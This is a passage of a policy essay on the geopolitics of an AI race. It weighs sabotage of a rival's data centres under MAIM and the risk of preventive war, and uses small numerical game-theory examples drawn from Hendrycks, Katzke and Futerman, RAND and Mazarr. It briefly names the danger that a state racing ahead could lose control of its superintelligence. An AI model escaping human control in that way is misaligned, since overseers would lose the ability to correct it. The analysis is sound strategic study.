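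Hendrycks and Khoja answer that ambiguity can deter. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also think that most forecasts allow months or years between the start of recursion and superintelligence. Another critic, David Abecassis, has warned that it might take days or weeks.

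The power grid is a weak comparison because everyone notices a national blackout, and the attacker knows that it has done something extreme. A company that gives one more research task to an AI system may not think it has done anything to a foreign government. Early sabotage could serve as a warning to the leader that it had gone too far, as Delaney, Hendrycks and Khoja all note, but only if the leader recognised the sabotage and knew who was responsible. The covert methods least likely to start a war are therefore also the least effective as warnings.

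Sabotage might also only slow the leader down. Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND critique, thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Developers could also spread training over many locations. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI may make computer networks and laboratories so secure that sabotage stops working. MAIM would then rest on missiles alone, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

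Whether a delay is worth the risk depends on whether the rival can catch up during it. In the example of the region, the rival loses 40 over 25 years if the shift comes at once, or 1.6 a year. A six-month delay that only postpones the shift is worth 0.8, so almost any retaliation would make sabotage a bad choice. If the rival caught up in those six months and so cancelled the shift, the delay would be worth 40. The American lead over China in AI models is somewhere between a few months and nine months, so a six-month delay could remove most of it if China's own programme were not disrupted in return. It probably would be, because Chinese data centres are vulnerable to the same methods.

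Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that threats or acts of sabotage will slow American AI development by at least six months. This figure is the product of three estimates: a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it will then attack or sabotage American AI, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. These are one analyst's opinions, and they are not fully independent, since China would be less likely to act if it expected the United States to hit back. Still, a 25% chance of losing at least six months is a serious risk for a state whose lead is about that long.

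### If a lead is worth racing for, it is worth attacking

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that people who want the United States to race to superintelligence should, on their own assumptions, expect racing to be extremely dangerous. Those people assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and well informed enough to see this. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption.

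If China's government is rational and well informed, it will also see that an American superintelligence could end China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. It might then risk a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, hoping that the United States would not start a nuclear war in response. American advocates have given it reason to worry. For example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written about using AI to secure lasting military superiority for democracies, which he compared to an "eternal 1991".

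Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but that contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. It might keep the project secret, but the project would be too big to hide. Or its rivals might believe they could still win, but then the race is close and the state may lose.

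The last possibility probably describes 2026 best. Chinese developers are close enough to the American leaders to hope to catch up, so China has little reason to attack and the United States has little to threaten it with. A rival begins to feel threatened at about the point where the leader's advantage becomes large enough to use against it.

Katzke and Futerman add two more dangers. A state that rushes might lose control of its superintelligence, and even if it kept control, the few people in charge of the system could gain enough power to end democracy at home. If governments take these dangers seriously, each would prefer no race to winning one. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does best by racing whatever the other does.

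Suppose a state values the outcomes at 100 if both sides hold back, 80 if it races alone, 30 if both race, and 0 if only the other side races. Racing guarantees it at least 30, and holding back is better only if it thinks the other side is more than 60% likely to hold back too. Inspections that raised this estimate from 50% to 70% would change its choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the other side does, so inspections would not change the state's choice unless they came with penalties.

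Katzke and Futerman's argument is a good reply to people who want to race because the winner would dominate the world. It is weaker against people who want a modest lead, since a lead that cannot threaten China's survival gives China no reason to fight over it. Katzke and Futerman accept this and say the United States can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Governments may also be less rational or less well informed than Katzke and Futerman assume, in which case the risk of war depends on what leaders believe.

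### How likely preventive war is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) analyse three ways a preventive war over AI might come about, and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. The research organisation RAND published a version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which Clark (2025) quotes in the AI newsletter *Import AI 430*. The RAND version lists four factors that affect the risk: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

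The last of these includes the belief that a stronger rival would make excessive coercive demands. So a state that talks openly about what it will extract from others once it is ahead gives them a reason to stop it from getting ahead.

War would look attractive only if leaders expected AI to bring a sudden and lasting military advantage and believed they could use force without starting a general war. According to the RAND version, leaders who believed all this "might roll the iron dice". If armies and economies absorb AI slowly, rivals will think they have time to catch up. Leaders would also weigh how hard an attack would be, and a state can make one harder by spreading out and protecting its data centres.

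Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A probable reason is that the state with the monopoly has better weapons, and so less to fear from a war. Such an attack would be brute force rather than coercion, because the leader would destroy the rival's programme itself instead of relying on a promise to stop that it did not trust.

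In a later article, Burdette and three RAND colleagues considered six ways AI might contribute to war, including preventive attack, accidents and bad advice from AI systems. According to RAND's summary, they found each unlikely to start a major war directly, because nuclear deterrence and leaders' usual caution in crises would still apply.

The history of nuclear weapons supports this judgement. Ten states have built them, and nobody bombed their nuclear facilities before they had their first weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and with the United States it bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025,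 but none of those countries had nuclear weapons.

Covert action has a longer record against stronger opponents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American cyber operations against North Korea's nuclear program, and the attacks on Iran. The operations against North Korea did not stop its program, and it now has nuclear weapons.

The nuclear record may still understate the risk of preventive attacks over AI. A state that already has an arsenal can still deter a rival that builds its first bomb. Washington could tolerate a Chinese bomb because China could not use it to disarm the United States. A state could not rely on deterrence in the same way if a rival's AI lead seemed about to make retaliation impossible. An attack on AI laboratories would be harder to justify, though, because they mostly sell commercial products, while a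 nuclear weapons programme has an obvious military purpose.

Rendall and colleagues share some of these doubts. They think many officials will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless activity. But they note that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and they think a similar gamble would be most likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could also turn a crisis over the island into a war, even if neither side set out to fight over AI.

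Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a state might attack because it feared an AI-enabled disarming strike, even if such a strike was impossible. This makes a leading state that boasts about its AI especially dangerous, since its claims can frighten a rival into attacking even if they are false.

### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes an alternative to MAIM's mutual threats of sabotage. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and thinks testing and manufacturing will delay much of its effect. If so, no single moment would let one state dominate the others. He also thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because nuclear peace came from each side knowing it could not get away with a first strike, while MAIM depends on constant readiness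 to strike first.

Under Mazarr's plan, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and each would learn as much as it could about the other's progress. The United States would keep investing in AI so that it never fell far enough behind to panic. Most importantly, it would protect its society and AI industry well enough to survive an attack and respond to it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience and preparation against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons over trying to win the race or slow it.

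This conflicts directly with *Superintelligence Strategy*, which recommends leaving data centres exposed because a state that could no longer sabotage its rival might panic. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare heavy protection to the missile defences that the superpowers gave up in 1972.

The disagreement depends on what the rival fears losing. Resilience works well against a rival that fears losing influence but badly against one that fears for its survival. In the example of the region, preventing the shift is worth 40 to the rival. Suppose an attack on the leader's programme would certainly succeed and the rival would lose 30 to retaliation, so it attacks. If protection cuts the chance of success to 50%, the attack is worth only 20 on average, less than the loss from retaliation, and the rival stays at peace, as in Mazarr's case. Now suppose the rival expects the shift to destroy it as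 a state and values preventing the shift at 200. Even a 50% chance of success is then worth 100, so the rival attacks anyway, probably with more force to make up for the protection.

Mazarr thinks rivals will mostly be in the first position, and that neither the American nor the Chinese government yet seems to expect a sudden defeat. His proposal is the safer one while that remains true. Promises not to attack would be hardest to keep if an abrupt jump became visible, and he concedes that a single clear threshold could change both sides' thinking.

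### How long a lead stays usable

A leader can coerce a strong rival only while its lead is large enough to make its threats matter and the rival has not yet begun to undermine that lead. This period may be short because the rival acts on what it expects to happen.

Suppose a leader needs to be 18 months ahead before it can extract anything important. It is 7 months ahead now and gains a month every month, so it will get there in 11 months. The rival takes 3 months to notice the trend. If it then needs 6 months to prepare sabotage, it strikes in month 9, and the leader never gets far enough ahead for its threats to work. If it needs 12 months, it strikes in month 15, and the leader has 4 months to use its advantage. Real governments would not be so precise, but the rival could plausibly strike first, because cyberattacks take less time to prepare than satellites and interceptors take to build.

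Secrecy could give the leader more time before rivals act, but when the leader makes a threat by revealing what it can do, the rival also learns what to sabotage. A sudden demand with a short deadline would leave the rival little time for sabotage, but this would work at most once or twice, because the rival would then have proof that the leader makes demands when it is ahead.

This limit would not apply to a lead that grew faster than rivals could react. People who expect AI to automate AI research think such a lead is possible. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the process to take months to years, which may or may not be fast enough. But the more governments believe in such a jump, the earlier they will want to act against whoever seems likely to make it first.

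Most states could not contest the lead in this way, because they have neither the cyber forces to damage the leader's data centres nor the nuclear weapons to make it dangerous for the leader to retaliate. The leader could use its AI lead against them for as long as the lead lasted. But if it coerced such states, China or Russia would see its demands and could better judge what to expect if they waited.
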